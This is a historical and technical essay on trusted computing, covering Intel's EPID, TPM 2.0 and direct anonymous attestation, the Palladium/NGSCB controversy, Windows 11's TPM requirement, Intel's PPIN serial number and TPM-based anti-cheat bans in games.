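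Intel put EPID in chipsets from 2008 and in processors from 2011, and had issued more than 2.5 billion credentials by September 2016, according to Intel's *A Cost-Effective Foundation for End-to-End IoT Security* (2016). Intel used it to protect firmware updates and to enforce digital rights management (DRM), among other things, and the TCG made it a standard for attestation. Intel had given up on a readable serial number in 2000, but it went on to ship billions of chips with a secret identity that protected privacy much better.

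In the same paper, Intel promised that nobody could trace a signature to a device, "including the manufacturer". Whether that is true depends on how the chip gets its secret. In DAA, the TPM chooses the secret, f, and the issuer never sees it. But Intel generated EPID credentials in its own factories and in a special key facility. Anyone with a copy of a chip's secret can recognise the chip's signatures with the same calculation that websites use to block a leaked secret. Intel's promise therefore holds only if Intel kept no copies, which customers could not check.

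Intel has since stopped using EPID for Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature that runs programs in protected areas of memory. Its server processors from the third generation of Xeon Scalable onward do not support EPID. Intel said in 2022 that data-centre customers preferred ordinary signatures because these gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure. On 2 April 2025 Intel shut down the service that checked EPID signatures from SGX. SGX now supports only attestation with ECDSA, a standard signature scheme in which each public key has one private key. Intel had warned in its 2016 paper that such a one-to-one match reveals the signer's identity.

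This choice makes sense for a company that checks its own servers, because it wants to know which server is answering. The effect on people at home is less clear. Other uses of EPID did not depend on the SGX service, so they may continue even though the service has closed.

### TPM 2.0 and the manufacturers

The TCG released TPM 2.0 in 2014. In TPM 1.2, one owner had controlled everything, and an owner who switched the TPM off for the sake of privacy also lost its help with disk encryption. TPM 2.0 divides the keys into groups called hierarchies, each with its own password or other controls:

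- The storage hierarchy is for the PC's owner, who can use it for tasks such as disk encryption.
- The endorsement hierarchy contains the EK and other keys that could identify the TPM. The owner can switch it off and still use the storage hierarchy.
- The platform hierarchy is for the PC maker's firmware, and it is on each time the PC restarts.
- The null hierarchy is for temporary keys, which the TPM discards at each restart.

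The TPM calculates the main keys in a hierarchy from a large secret number called a seed. Changing the endorsement hierarchy's seed would produce a new EK, but this is not a practical way to avoid tracking because the manufacturer's certificate is for the old EK. Without a certificate for the new EK, a stranger can't use it to verify that the TPM is genuine.

TPM 2.0's signed reports also include the number of times the TPM has restarted and its firmware version. A website might use these values to match two reports signed with different keys, so the TPM scrambles them when it signs with a key from the storage hierarchy.

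But the new version of DAA had worse problems. *One TPM to Bind Them All* (2017), by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, recounts a finding by Acar and colleagues that a PC could give a TPM 2.0 chip almost any base and get back the matching pseudonym. An attacker who took over a PC could go through a website's old records, have the TPM calculate the pseudonym for each random base, and see which ones matched. Proofs that were anonymous when the user made them could then be traced to that TPM. The same weakness made the TPM's secret easier to find. On one common type of elliptic curve, it could cut security from 128 bits to 85, making an attack trillions of times easier.

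An earlier proposal to fix a related flaw had the TPM add its own random number to each signature. Camenisch and colleagues objected that a TPM with a back door could use this number to leak its identity without the PC or the user noticing. They designed a version without this channel. By the time they published, the TCG had adopted some of their changes and was reviewing the rest.

Only the manufacturer, or someone who had interfered with its work, could produce a chip with a back door. Loutfi and Jøsang think the TCG ignored this whole class of threat. They say the TCG defined privacy as preventing websites and other remote parties from linking a TPM's signatures. That definition leaves out the TPM's manufacturer, the PC maker and any police or intelligence agency that can make them hand over information. Buyers can hardly choose a TPM they trust, because the chip comes with the PC and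 many buyers don't know it is there.

Loutfi and Jøsang's most specific complaint concerns the platform hierarchy, which the PC maker's firmware can use to certify new keys in the endorsement hierarchy after somebody has changed the seed. The TCG meant this to let users prove that a TPM was still genuine, but they think it also lets a manufacturer track the machine after its owner has tried to give it a new identity. They want the TCG to remove the feature.

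The criticism is persuasive for EKs and privacy CAs. If a website has recorded an EK, the police can ask the manufacturer which PC it went into, then ask the shop who bought that PC. If the website has recorded an attestation key, they can start with the privacy CA's files. Loutfi and Jøsang write that DAA would also let manufacturers and police track users. That does not follow if the TPM obeys the protocol, because the issuer never learns the TPM's secret, f, and has nothing useful to hand over. Their claim holds only if the TPM leaks f or does not choose it at random. They offer no evidence that any manufacturer has sold such a TPM, but a user could not easily find out.

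### What people use now

*Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025), a survey of the field, names DAA in TPMs and EPID in SGX as the largest deployments of this kind of cryptography, with billions of devices between them. But a device can include DAA without using it, and Loutfi and Jøsang wrote in 2016 that DAA had failed to catch on, and that neither it nor the privacy CA had ever really protected users of TPM 1.2.

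Engineers have not abandoned direct anonymous attestation (DAA). Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture*, drafted a way to fit it into the IETF's general scheme for attestation. Related methods are in everyday use in software, where they don't depend on a chip maker. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* lists the messaging app Signal's private groups, the Dutch identity app Yivi, and anonymous tokens at Cloudflare and Meta.

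Recent work on TPMs mostly builds on the older designs. *ESAU* (2026), which proposes a way to check large numbers of connected devices, describes a third-party privacy CA that certifies substitute keys. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a paper on how to check programs that connect to a server, explains that the EK lets a verifier confirm that an attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM. The Trusted Computing Group still maintains the format of EK certificates and published version 2.7 in March 2026.

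*Peacock* describes the most direct arrangement, in which the verifier receives the device's EK certificate and then checks that the attestation key belongs to the same TPM. No privacy CA sits in between, so the verifier knows exactly which device it is dealing with. A company that monitors its own PCs needs to know this to find the one that an attacker has broken into. If an unrelated website used the same procedure, it would get a permanent identifier that the visitor could not fake.

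## Palladium and the dispute over who controls a PC

Direct anonymous attestation, published in 2004, could hide which PC was answering a website. But by then the main dispute over trusted computing was about what a PC might have to prove about its software, and what could happen to an owner who had changed it. That dispute had become public in 2002 with Palladium, Microsoft's plan for a protected environment inside Windows.

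Levy (2002) revealed Microsoft's plan for Palladium in *The Big Secret*, an article in Newsweek's issue of 1 July 2002 that was online by 23 June. Microsoft hoped to include Palladium in a version of Windows due around 2004, and Intel and AMD had agreed to make chips for it. The project began in 1997 with Peter Biddle, Microsoft's liaison with DVD drive makers, who was looking for a way to stop people copying films.

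Biddle decided that "a blob is a blob", meaning that every file poses the same problem. A studio that sends a film to a customer's PC and a patient who sends medical records to an insurer's PC both want to control data on a machine that somebody else owns. The phrase comes from notes that Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote about a Microsoft briefing. Hettinga (2002) forwarded the notes to a cryptography mailing list in *Palladium summary?*.

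### How Palladium differed from the TCPA's chip

The TCPA had specified a single chip, the TPM, which PC makers could add to an otherwise ordinary machine. Palladium needed a similar chip, as well as changes to the processor, the chipset, the graphics hardware and the connections for keyboards and mice. It also added a small protected kernel that would run beside Windows. Microsoft first called the kernel the "nub" or "Trusted Operating Root", and later the "nexus".

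The two designs also recorded different software. On a PC with a TPM, the chain of hashes began with the BIOS, while Palladium's chip would record only the hash of the nexus. Biddle (2002), replying to critics on the same mailing list in August, wrote that Palladium treated the BIOS and Windows as untrusted, and that the nexus might load days after Windows had started. Windows was too big and changed too often for outsiders to vouch for every version, but they might be able to review a small nexus, whose source code Microsoft promised to publish.

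In 2002 the two projects weren't compatible. Biddle said that the current TPM, version 1.1, lacked functions that Palladium needed. A year later, in its *Next-Generation Secure Computing Base - Technical FAQ*, Microsoft (2003) expected the next version, TPM 1.2, to serve as Palladium's security chip. People who treated the projects as one in 2002 were therefore wrong about the products then on sale, although the industry was heading that way.

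### Four protections, and a diary that won't open

Microsoft's Brian LaMacchia summed up the aim in a set of slides as to "protect software from software" (LaMacchia, in *An Overview of Palladium*). Palladium would do this with four features:

- Isolated memory would be closed to all programs except the one using it. Even Windows would have no access, so a virus that had taken over Windows could not read a password there.
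- Protected input and output would carry keystrokes to a program, and its display to the screen, by a path that other software could neither watch nor imitate. This would defeat programs that record what people type. It would also stop people capturing a film from the screen, although the first version would leave sound unprotected.
- Sealed storage would encrypt a file so that only chosen software on one particular PC could open it.
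- Remote attestation would let a program prove to a distant party what it was and which nexus it was running on.

Sealed storage is the least familiar of these, and Schoen's notes explain it in enough detail to show what would happen to one file. Suppose that Ruth Adler, the invented forum user with epilepsy, keeps a diary on a Palladium PC.

1. The diary program asks the nexus to seal the text. The nexus passes the text to the security chip, along with the hash of the nexus that may read it later. A real hash has 160 bits, but call this one 3F9A.
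2. The chip puts the hash and a random number in front of the text, then encrypts everything with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Because of the random number, sealing the same text twice gives different results. Otherwise a program could seal a blank page and use the result as a serial number for the PC.
3. The program saves the encrypted file on the ordinary hard disk.
4. The next day Ruth opens her diary. The chip decrypts the file, compares 3F9A with the hash of the nexus now running, finds that they match and returns the text.
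5. Ruth then installs a modified nexus that lets her inspect the memory of other programs. It runs normally, but its hash is C270. When she tries to open the diary, the chip decrypts the file, sees 3F9A and discards the text.

The diary opens again if Ruth goes back to the original nexus. If a virus emails the file to a stranger, the chip in the stranger's PC has a different key and can't decrypt it. The nexus would apply the same kind of test to programs, so a doctored copy of the diary software would also fail.

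Ruth has good reason to want this protection for her diary, but the chip would protect a rented film or a memo from her employer against Ruth in the same way. Whoever wrote the program that sealed a file would also decide whether the file could move to another PC. According to Schoen's notes, Microsoft planned to let programmers forbid the move, allow it with a local user's authorisation such as a password, or allow it with a third party's consent. A diary program would presumably ask for Ruth's password, while a film player could contact the film company for consent.

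### Why the objection moved from tracking to control

Some critics still worried about tracking. EPIC's *Microsoft Palladium* used government documents to show that the technology involved "unique machine identifiers", and compared the problem to the Pentium III serial number. Jason Catlett, who had helped lead the 1999 boycott, told Internet News in *Is Microsoft's Palladium a Trojan Horse?* that no new name would make it acceptable for Microsoft "to be in charge of so much information".

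Microsoft was better prepared for this complaint than Intel had been. It promised in its technical FAQ that Palladium, unlike a processor serial number, would reveal no identity without the user's permission. Outside services would certify substitute keys, much as a privacy CA does for a TPM. The chip would perform potentially identifying operations only once each time the PC was switched on. The hash of the nexus would be the same on every PC that ran it.

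Even if all these safeguards worked perfectly, the objection about control would remain. A website's operator could still check what software a PC was running, and block the PC if they disapproved of that software, without knowing whose PC it was.

Websites in 2003 could not reliably tell what software a visitor was using, as *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (Schoen, 2003), the EFF's analysis, explains. Some banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and Microsoft's MSN site had briefly refused to serve pages to any other. Customers got round both restrictions by setting their browsers to identify themselves as Internet Explorer. Remote attestation would prevent this. Owners could still install whatever they liked and could refuse to send a report of their software, but they could not send a false one, and a website could treat a refusal as a failed test.

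Schoen argued that people's ability to conceal which software they used had protected competition, because nobody can punish a customer for using a rival's program without being able to detect it. His best example was Samba, free software whose developers had studied how Windows file servers communicate and written a substitute that Windows PCs could not distinguish from the original. If Windows PCs required attestation, Microsoft could make them reject connections to Samba, however faithfully it imitated a Windows server.

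### Anderson and Stallman

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, published the first version of his *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* (2002) on 26 June, three days after Levy's article began to circulate. It became the standard text for opponents. By the revised edition, *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), he was less worried about tracking than about the cost of switching away from Microsoft.

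Anderson imagined a law firm that wanted to replace Microsoft Office with its free rival OpenOffice. In 2003 the firm only had to install the software, train its staff and convert its files. Five years later, it might hold protected documents from a thousand clients and need a signed digital certificate from each before it could move them.

Some invented figures show what this would be worth to Microsoft. If changing software costs the firm £20,000, Microsoft can charge up to £20,000 more than a rival before the firm gains by leaving. If getting each of the thousand permissions also takes an hour of a clerk's time, at £30 an hour, leaving costs £50,000, and Microsoft can charge up to £50,000 more. Anderson cited economists who had concluded that a software company is worth about what it would cost all its customers to switch. He thought this explained Bill Gates's remark in Levy's article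 that Microsoft had started with music but found email and documents "far more interesting domains".

Digital rights management (DRM) came first. Anderson described how a PC would prove to Disney that it was running an approved player before Disney sent it *Snow White*. Disney could set further conditions, such as a dollar for each viewing or a limit on where in the world the customer could watch. Record companies might sell CDs that played only three times, for a third of the price. In his account, Intel started the effort to protect its business, because it wanted the PC to be the centre of the home network and might lose that place to other devices if the PC couldn't enforce the studios' terms.

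Anderson's most alarming prediction was remote censorship. Media players would download blacklists of pirated songs and refuse to play them, and other programs could use the same method on any document. Anderson expected the police to use it first, against an image of child abuse or a manual for sabotaging railway signals, followed by litigants in libel and copyright cases. Eventually a dictator's secret police could punish a dissident by deleting everything she had ever written on the system, including her children's birthday cards. William Tyndale had printed more than 50,000 copies of the New Testament before the authorities caught and burned him. Anderson feared that authorities could delete a banned electronic book no matter how many copies had been distributed.

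An off switch did not reassure Anderson, because the chip would withhold the keys to the owner's files if it were switched off. He compared the pressure to leave it on with the pressure to use Microsoft Word, which many people used because their colleagues sent them Word documents. Rapoza, in *Microsoft Aims for Protection—From Users*, made the same point in the trade paper eWeek. The choice also might not stay voluntary. Anderson called the TPM the "Fritz chip" after Senator Fritz Hollings, whose failed bill would have made such technology compulsory in consumer electronics.

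Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, started from the broader question of whom a computer should obey. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (Stallman, 2002), he renamed the plan "treacherous computing". His examples were more about evidence than entertainment. In one, a boss emails an order to do something risky, the message expires after two weeks, and the employee cannot show who gave the order. In another, a boss emails staff an order to shred audit documents, and a reporter who receives a copy of the order cannot open it on her PC.

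Stallman also warned that customers could not know in advance what they were agreeing to, because a program could download new rules after they had come to depend on it. He contrasted "treacherous" programs, which would only let users read a decrypted message on the screen, with GPG, a free encryption program that gives them an ordinary file to keep, forward or print. Stallman wrote that what supporters said about the benefits was "often correct, just not important."

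Both critics sometimes described what companies might build as though Palladium already included it. Microsoft had designed Palladium so that any operating system could still start, though Stallman feared that free ones would not run. Palladium also had no blacklist. The EFF explained more precisely that Palladium did not contain such controls but would make them very hard to escape if a software company added them. In 2003 a word processor could already download a list of forbidden documents, but a user could get around it by altering the program or opening the file with another one. Under Palladium, both the altered program and the substitute would fail the test for getting the key.

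### IBM's engineer and Microsoft reply

In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, David Safford (2002) of IBM Research accused the critics of confusing the TPM, Palladium and DRM with one another. He defended only the TPM, which he had tested on a PC under both Windows and Linux, and stressed that he was speaking for himself.

Some of Safford's corrections were plainly right. Anderson's FAQ had said that the chip "takes charge" when a PC starts, checking each piece of software and then executing it. Safford replied that a TPM executes nothing. It answers requests and cannot stop a program from running. He also found no lists of approved hardware or revoked serial numbers in the TCPA's specification. In his 2003 edition, Anderson called the chip a "passive monitoring component" but presented this as a change in the technology, although the chip Safford had tested in 2002 already worked that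 way. Anderson kept his claims about the two lists, but now assigned the checking to Microsoft's nexus.

Safford also argued that IBM's chip was meant to guard a user's keys against viruses and was poorly suited to DRM, which has to keep secrets from the owner. The chip was on a small board that the owner could unplug, and its designers had made no special effort to protect it from someone with laboratory equipment. Safford thought DRM "stupid" in any case, and said that condemning the TPM because a bad program might use it was like banning encryption because terrorists might use it.

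Weak tamper resistance would defeat copy protection for films, but not lock-in. One skilled person who extracts a film can put it on the internet for everyone, and Stallman too expected unprotected copies to get out. But a law firm with a thousand clients' documents would have to break the chips in its own PCs, since each has different keys, and few firms would try.

Near the end of his paper, Safford noted that IBM had never recorded its TPMs' endorsement keys, because no customer had asked, so it could not vouch for them. The chips in the PCs he was defending could seal files for their owners, but they could not yet do what critics feared most, which was to prove to an unfamiliar website that they were genuine. This limitation may have been more reassuring than Safford's main argument.

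But Microsoft held many patents on Palladium's hardware changes and had not promised to license them on reasonable terms, so Safford warned that it could easily keep Linux from using those changes.

Microsoft argued that owners could choose whether and how to use Palladium. Alan Geller, a manager on the project, told Computerworld that PCs would ship with Palladium turned off (*One month later, Microsoft offers Palladium details*). Biddle wrote that anyone could write Palladium programs without showing them to Microsoft, and that owners would decide which nexus and which programs to run. He challenged readers to name one thing they could do on an ordinary PC that a Palladium PC would prevent. Microsoft added in its FAQ that old music files would play as before and that Palladium could not find or delete unlicensed software. John Manferdelli, who ran the project, said in an interview published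 by Microsoft (2002) that Palladium did not require DRM, though it would provide "a more trusted base on which to build it".

These statements describe the design well but are weaker as an answer to Anderson, Stallman and Schoen. Microsoft promised that "machine owners are in complete control of their machines". Yet in the same FAQ it defined DRM as a system that goes on enforcing rules a user has accepted even if the machine's owner "subsequently tries to subvert them". An owner could reject the film player or the protected document, but could not change how it behaved after accepting it. Microsoft regarded this as honouring an agreement. Its critics doubted that customers would have much choice about accepting terms set by their bank, their employer or the seller of the only word processor their clients used.

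### Schoen's owner override

Some people wanted to fix trusted computing rather than stop it. Bill Arbaugh, a computer scientist who had helped develop the method of checking software as a PC starts, told eWeek in *Palladium Debate Heats Up* that "the fundamental issue is giving users control". Schoen proposed a way to give them that control in his 2003 analysis for the EFF.

He did not object to isolated memory or protected input and output. He called sealed storage "ingenious", though he noted that a program could use it to stop competing programs from reading its files. He objected to remote attestation as the industry had designed it, because a bank, for example, would see the same unexpected hash whether a virus had altered a PC's software or the owner had changed it on purpose.

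Schoen proposed a remedy he called Owner Override, which would let a PC's owner choose the contents of the attestation report. If a website required an approved browser, an owner using a different one could sit down at the PC, prove her ownership, and have the hardware sign a statement that she was running the approved browser. A virus could not do this because it could not be physically present. In Schoen's words, attestation would then reveal whether the software had changed "without your knowledge". A company would count as the owner of its office PCs, so its employees could not use the override to deceive it.

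Overriding a report helps the owner only if the website cannot tell that it was overridden, because otherwise the website would reject it. But then the website cannot be sure that any report is true. How much this matters depends on whom the check is meant to catch.

| Who is checking | What they fear | Ordinary attestation | With owner override |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank checking a customer's PC | A virus has altered the software | Detects it | Detects it, unless a swindler talks the customer into overriding |
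| A company checking its own laptops | Staff have installed something forbidden | Detects it | Detects it, because the company is the owner |
| A game server checking a player's PC | The player is cheating | Detects it | Learns nothing reliable |
| A film service checking a customer's PC | The customer will copy the film | Detects an unapproved player | Learns nothing reliable |
| A patient checking a clinic's server | The clinic is copying records it promised not to keep | Detects altered software | Learns nothing reliable |

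Schoen accepted the loss in games, and in projects such as SETI@home that send calculations to volunteers' PCs and have to trust the results. He wrote that PCs could not prevent such cheating before, so the override took nothing away. The clinic is a harder case for a digital rights group, because the override always benefits the owner of the machine that receives the data, and here it would help an institution deceive an individual. Biddle's "a blob is a blob" applies here too, because a method that stops a clinic misusing a patient's records will also stop a customer copying a film.

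The proposal suited home users in 2003, who were far more likely to face a demand for attestation than to make one. It would have been bad for anyone who needed to check a machine whose owner had a reason to lie, because even an honest report from that machine would have been no more trustworthy than the owner's word.

### Microsoft's retreat

In January 2003, Microsoft renamed Palladium the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB). According to Neowin's *What's in a name?* (2003), product manager Mario Juarez said Microsoft had long intended the change, but admitted that the attention and "misunderstanding" around the old name were also a factor. The company also faced a possible legal fight with a small firm over the name. CITP's *Microsoft De-Names Palladium*, a post on a Princeton technology policy blog, called the name's bad connotations the more likely reason, though it considered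 many of them undeserved.

That May, Microsoft featured NGSCB most prominently at WinHEC, its conference for hardware makers. In *Secure PC Effort Continues* (2003), the independent research firm Directions on Microsoft doubted that NGSCB would be ready for the next Windows, code-named Longhorn and by then due in late 2005. It also warned that hardware makers might not redesign so many parts when nobody knew whether customers wanted them.

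A year later, at the next WinHEC, the trade magazine CRN reported that Microsoft had confirmed it was shelving the project (*Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage*). Juarez denied this the following day, telling eWeek that NGSCB was "alive and kicking" (Naraine 2004, *Microsoft*). The reports conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they all describe a redesign prompted by customers and software companies that did not want to rewrite their programs. Under the original plan, the nexus would protect only programs written for it. Juarez gave Naraine two examples. A large British bank was interested but worried about changing its applications, and an American manufacturer wanted to authenticate remote staff and partners with something that worked "out of the box".

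Microsoft promised an update by the end of 2004 but did not provide one. At WinHEC in 2005 the company confirmed that it had postponed most of NGSCB, as IT World Canada reported. Longhorn would support the TPM and include secure startup, a feature to protect the data on a lost laptop. It would no longer include isolated programs or protected keyboards and screens. Greg Sullivan, a Windows product manager, said the rest "may ultimately be implemented over time".

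The evidence is strongest for developers' reluctance. It comes mainly from Juarez, who might have preferred that explanation to one about public hostility. But it was an embarrassing admission about a design Microsoft had promoted for two years, and the redesign he described was a direct response to developers' reluctance. Will Poole, a Microsoft vice-president, had identified another problem at the start, when he told Levy that the company would have to ship 100 million units before Palladium made a real difference. Developers had little reason to rewrite programs for PCs that hardly anyone owned, and customers had little reason to buy those PCs without the programs. Microsoft's schedule made this worse, since officials had said customers would notice no effect until a second version, for which they gave no date.

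Criticism clearly contributed to the new name, but there is less evidence that it influenced the later decisions. Neowin presented the release of the source code as a response to critics, but Levy had already reported that plan in the first article about Palladium. The two companies Juarez described did not share the critics' fears; they liked the idea of checking other people's machines but objected to the work it would take. The protests may have made software companies warier of committing themselves, but none of the 2004 and 2005 reports quotes a company giving this reason.

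Delays to Windows are the most ambiguous factor in the cuts. Longhorn's expected release slipped from about 2004 to late 2005 and then to late 2006, which should have given the NGSCB team more time. But a company struggling to finish an operating system has good reason to drop an incomplete feature, and Cherry (2004), in *NGSCB*, noted that this one "was never fully developed". No report directly attributes the cuts to the Windows schedule.

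### What reached Windows Vista

Longhorn went on sale to consumers as Windows Vista in January 2007. Secure startup had become part of BitLocker, which encrypts the hard disk and came with the more expensive editions. On a PC with a suitable TPM, BitLocker seals the disk's encryption key under hashes of the BIOS and the software that starts Windows. If a thief tampers with that software, or moves the disk to another PC, the TPM does not release the key.

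BitLocker applies the diary example to a whole disk, using the TPM's chain of hashes in place of Palladium's nexus. Unlike the systems the critics had feared, it sends no report to a website or film company, and it creates a 48-digit recovery password that unlocks the disk even when the hashes don't match. Whoever holds that password, usually the owner or the employer's IT department, can change the software and still get the files back.

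Stallman later accepted that this use was harmless. In a 2015 postscript he called the TPM "a total failure" as a basis for DRM and saw no immediate reason to keep it out of PCs. He changed his mind in 2022 because TPM 2.0 could support remote attestation and DRM, and wrote that the threat he had described twenty years earlier had become "terrifyingly real".

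## How chip identities became standard after the protests

Chip identities became standard after the protests, even though Intel had given up the Pentium III serial number and Microsoft had shelved most of Palladium. By 2022 Windows 11 required a TPM, and Intel had been putting a new serial number in its server processors for years.

### From Army laptops to Windows 11

The first large buyers of TPMs were organisations that wanted to protect and recognise their own machines. The US Army decided in 2006 to require a TPM in all its computers, according to Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006). The Army had already bought Dell and Gateway laptops with TPM 1.2 that March.

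A year later the rule covered the whole US military. The Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices*, a memo of 3 July 2007, required every new server, desktop, laptop and handheld computer to include a TPM 1.2 or later where one was available. Anyone who bought a machine without one had to justify it in writing. The memo mostly concerned encryption, but officials also wanted the TPM to identify machines, and gave "requirements for device authentication" as a reason for including it.

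The department was following the market as much as leading it. PC makers already built TPMs into virtually all the computers they shipped to companies and governments, according to Route Fifty's *Presumed sensitive* (2007). *Enterprise Security*, an undated guide for businesses from the Trusted Computing Group, reports that more than 100 million computers had a TPM and that some large companies also required one in their tenders. The chip "never saw much use" outside certain business and government applications, according to Hackaday (2025).

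One of the military's current uses for the TPM is asset management, which NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) recommends. This was the least ambitious use that Intel had proposed for its serial number.

Home users got TPMs mainly because Microsoft changed its rules for PC makers. From July 2016, a new PC model needed TPM 2.0, turned on by default, to qualify for Windows certification. According to Engadget's *Microsoft confirms the Windows 11 TPM security requirement isn't going anywhere*, that version became the hardware standard for Windows computers. The certification rules applied only to manufacturers, so someone with an older PC could still run Windows 10 without a TPM.

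Windows 11, which Microsoft released on 5 October 2021, extended the requirement to people who already owned a PC. Microsoft treats a machine without TPM 2.0 as unsupported, displays a warning and may withhold updates, according to Petri's *No U-Turn on Windows 11 TPM Requirement Despite Looming End of Support*. Determined owners can bypass the check, but few people want to depend on an operating system that may stop receiving security fixes.

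Some critics repeated the objections of 2002. The security research group secret club (2021) wrote that Windows 11's TPM requirement "furthers the agenda to protect the PC against you, its owner". A more common complaint was that Microsoft had invented a reason to sell new PCs, as Thurrott's *Non-Negotiable* recalls. The TPM was only part of that complaint, because Windows 11 also excluded many older processors, including some in PCs that had a TPM.

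Microsoft kept its TPM 2.0 requirement for Windows 11 despite the protests. In December 2024 Steven Hosking, a senior product manager at the company, called TPM 2.0 "a non-negotiable standard for the future of Windows", although more than 61% of Windows PCs still ran Windows 10, according to Slashdot's *FSF Urges Moving Off Microsoft's GitHub to Protest Windows 11's Requiring TPM*.

### What people objected to in October 2025

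The requirement began to cause problems for PC owners when free support for Windows 10 ended on 14 October 2025. The month before, Consumer Reports (2025) had written to Microsoft about an estimated 200 to 400 million PCs that could not move to Windows 11. Consumer Reports considered it hypocritical to promote Windows 11 as a security improvement while leaving so many machines open to attack and charging their owners $30 for one more year of fixes.

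Other campaigners focused on waste. Nathan Proctor of the consumer group PIRG said in 404 Media's *The End of Windows 10 Support Is an E-Waste Disaster* that 400 million computers would "enter the waste stream". Hundreds of businesses signed a PIRG letter to Microsoft, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of businesses beg Microsoft not to kill off free Windows 10* mentions two petitions, one from PIRG with over 16,000 signatures and a French one with 43,000. Open Source Initiative's *End of 10* urges people to install Linux instead, partly for privacy, but its privacy complaint is about advertising and spyware in Windows.

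The Free Software Foundation was an exception. In a message to supporters that October, it called the TPM a "Treacherous Platform Module" and objected to cryptography that owners could not inspect or influence. Even the foundation's complaint was about control. None of these critics emphasized that each TPM has a permanent key that can identify the PC, even though identification had been the whole case against the Pentium III.

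Microsoft made concessions on support but kept the TPM requirement. It had already announced that users could get the extra year of updates free by backing up their settings to its cloud or redeeming points from its rewards programme. On 25 June 2026 it extended the updates for home users to 12 October 2027, according to a note added to Microsoft's *Stay secure with Windows 11, Copilot+ PCs and Windows 365* (2025).

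Consumer NZ, a New Zealand campaign group, claimed the extension as a win. Gelling (2026), in *Triumph for Windows 10 users as Microsoft extends free support*, reported that 28% of Windows PCs worldwide still ran Windows 10. That would be nearly 400 million machines if Microsoft's 2025 figure of 1.4 billion devices still held. Gelling suspected that Microsoft feared bad publicity when criminals began breaking into those PCs. James (2026), in *Microsoft extends free security updates for a second year*, pointed to a memory shortage that was making new PCs more expensive. The explanations are compatible, since high prices give people a reason to keep an old PC and to resent losing its updates.

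### The serial number in server processors

Intel also returned to plain serial numbers. Its Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN) is a factory-set 64-bit value that identifies one physical processor. Intel has supported it since its Ivy Bridge generation of the early 2010s, and AMD later added its own, according to Phoronix's *AMD Plumbing Linux Support For Reading The CPU's Protected Processor Identification Number*.

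A company with thousands of servers can use the PPIN to find and replace a faulty processor. Like the Pentium III's number, the PPIN is only an identifier, but that is enough for a company to keep an inventory of its own machines.

Intel put the PPIN in a register that only privileged software can read, whereas any program could read the Pentium III's number. Linux used to show the PPIN only in error logs. In *PPIN (Protected Processor Inventory Number) updates*, Intel engineer Luck (2022) proposed a file that would display it at any time, but only to root, the administrator's account. Luck argued that an inventory number that stayed hidden until something broke was "user hostile".

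A second register controls access to the PPIN. Code from coreboot, a free replacement for a computer's built-in firmware, names its two important bits, one to enable the number and one to lock the setting. Luck's code checks them as Linux starts:

- If the enable bit is 1, the kernel reads the PPIN and keeps a copy.
- If both bits are 0, the number is off but unlocked. The kernel turns it on and reads it.
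- If the enable bit is 0 and the lock bit is 1, the firmware has locked the number off, and the kernel leaves it hidden.

The same kernel therefore switches the Pentium III's number off when it starts and tries to switch the PPIN on.

Luck raised the privacy problem himself and gave four reasons not to worry. Intel enabled the PPIN only on server processors. Some desktop and laptop chips might contain one for PC makers' use, but the firmware in finished products locked it off. A server's firmware might also let the owner lock the PPIN. Finally, only root could read the new file.

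Borislav Petkov, who maintains this part of Linux, rejected most of these reasons. He replied that Intel could easily extend the number to other processors and that nobody should rely on the BIOS to protect users: "Never let the BIOS do your work for you." He accepted the last reason because root could already read the register directly and the file only made that more convenient. His doubts were sensible, because Intel had shipped some laptop chips with their serial numbers still working before the Pentium III went on sale.

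The default depends on the server. Lenovo's *Enabling Protected Processor Identification Number (PPIN)* explains how to turn on the number through a firmware menu. But on some machines, Lenovo adds, the menu entry is hidden and the number is on by default, which leaves administrators no obvious way to turn it off.

| | Pentium III serial number | PPIN |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is in use | Home and office PCs | Servers |
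| Who can read it | Any program | The kernel and administrators |
| State after a reset | On | Off until firmware or the operating system enables it |
| What firmware can do | Turn it off until the next reset | Enable it, or lock it off |
| What Linux does | Turns it off | Turns it on unless firmware has locked it off |
| Main use | Proposed for online shopping, content sales and inventory | Inventory and repairs |

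Lenovo's guide also refers readers to its instructions for Intel On Demand, a programme through which customers pay to activate extra features in a processor they already have. Intel can use the PPIN to tie such a purchase to one processor. Home users might well have disliked that, but companies that buy servers are used to licences tied to particular machines.

### Games that check the hardware

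Video games have brought TPM identification to people who never asked for it. A cheater whose account is banned can open another one, so publishers began to ban the PC as well. But cheaters could run software that reported false serial numbers for the PC's parts, the same weakness Schneier had found in Intel's number. A TPM makes this much harder because an invented endorsement key would have no manufacturer's certificate.

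Riot Games required TPM 2.0 for its shooter Valorant on Windows 11 from 2021. PC Gamer's *Valorant leads the charge on enforcing Windows TPM to perma-ban cheaters' hardware* explained that a banned player could no longer make up a new device identity. Riot later extended the rule to League of Legends. According to TechSpot's *League of Legends receives controversial Vanguard anti-cheat*, Riot could then ban processors as well as accounts, and fewer than 1% of the game's Windows 11 players had bypassed the operating system's own TPM requirement. Riot admitted that the news was "certainly divisive", since most players don't cheat and nobody enjoys installing more software because other people cheat.

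Activision introduced its checks for Call of Duty in stages. In August 2025 it began testing them in the background without excluding anyone (Activision, *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update*, 2025). When Black Ops 7 came out on 14 November, PC players needed TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot, a feature that lets a PC load only approved software as it starts (Activision, *Ready for Launch*, 2025). In December Activision extended the requirement to the free game Warzone, and the following April Activision (2026) warned players who had not complied that they would soon lose access to parts of the game.

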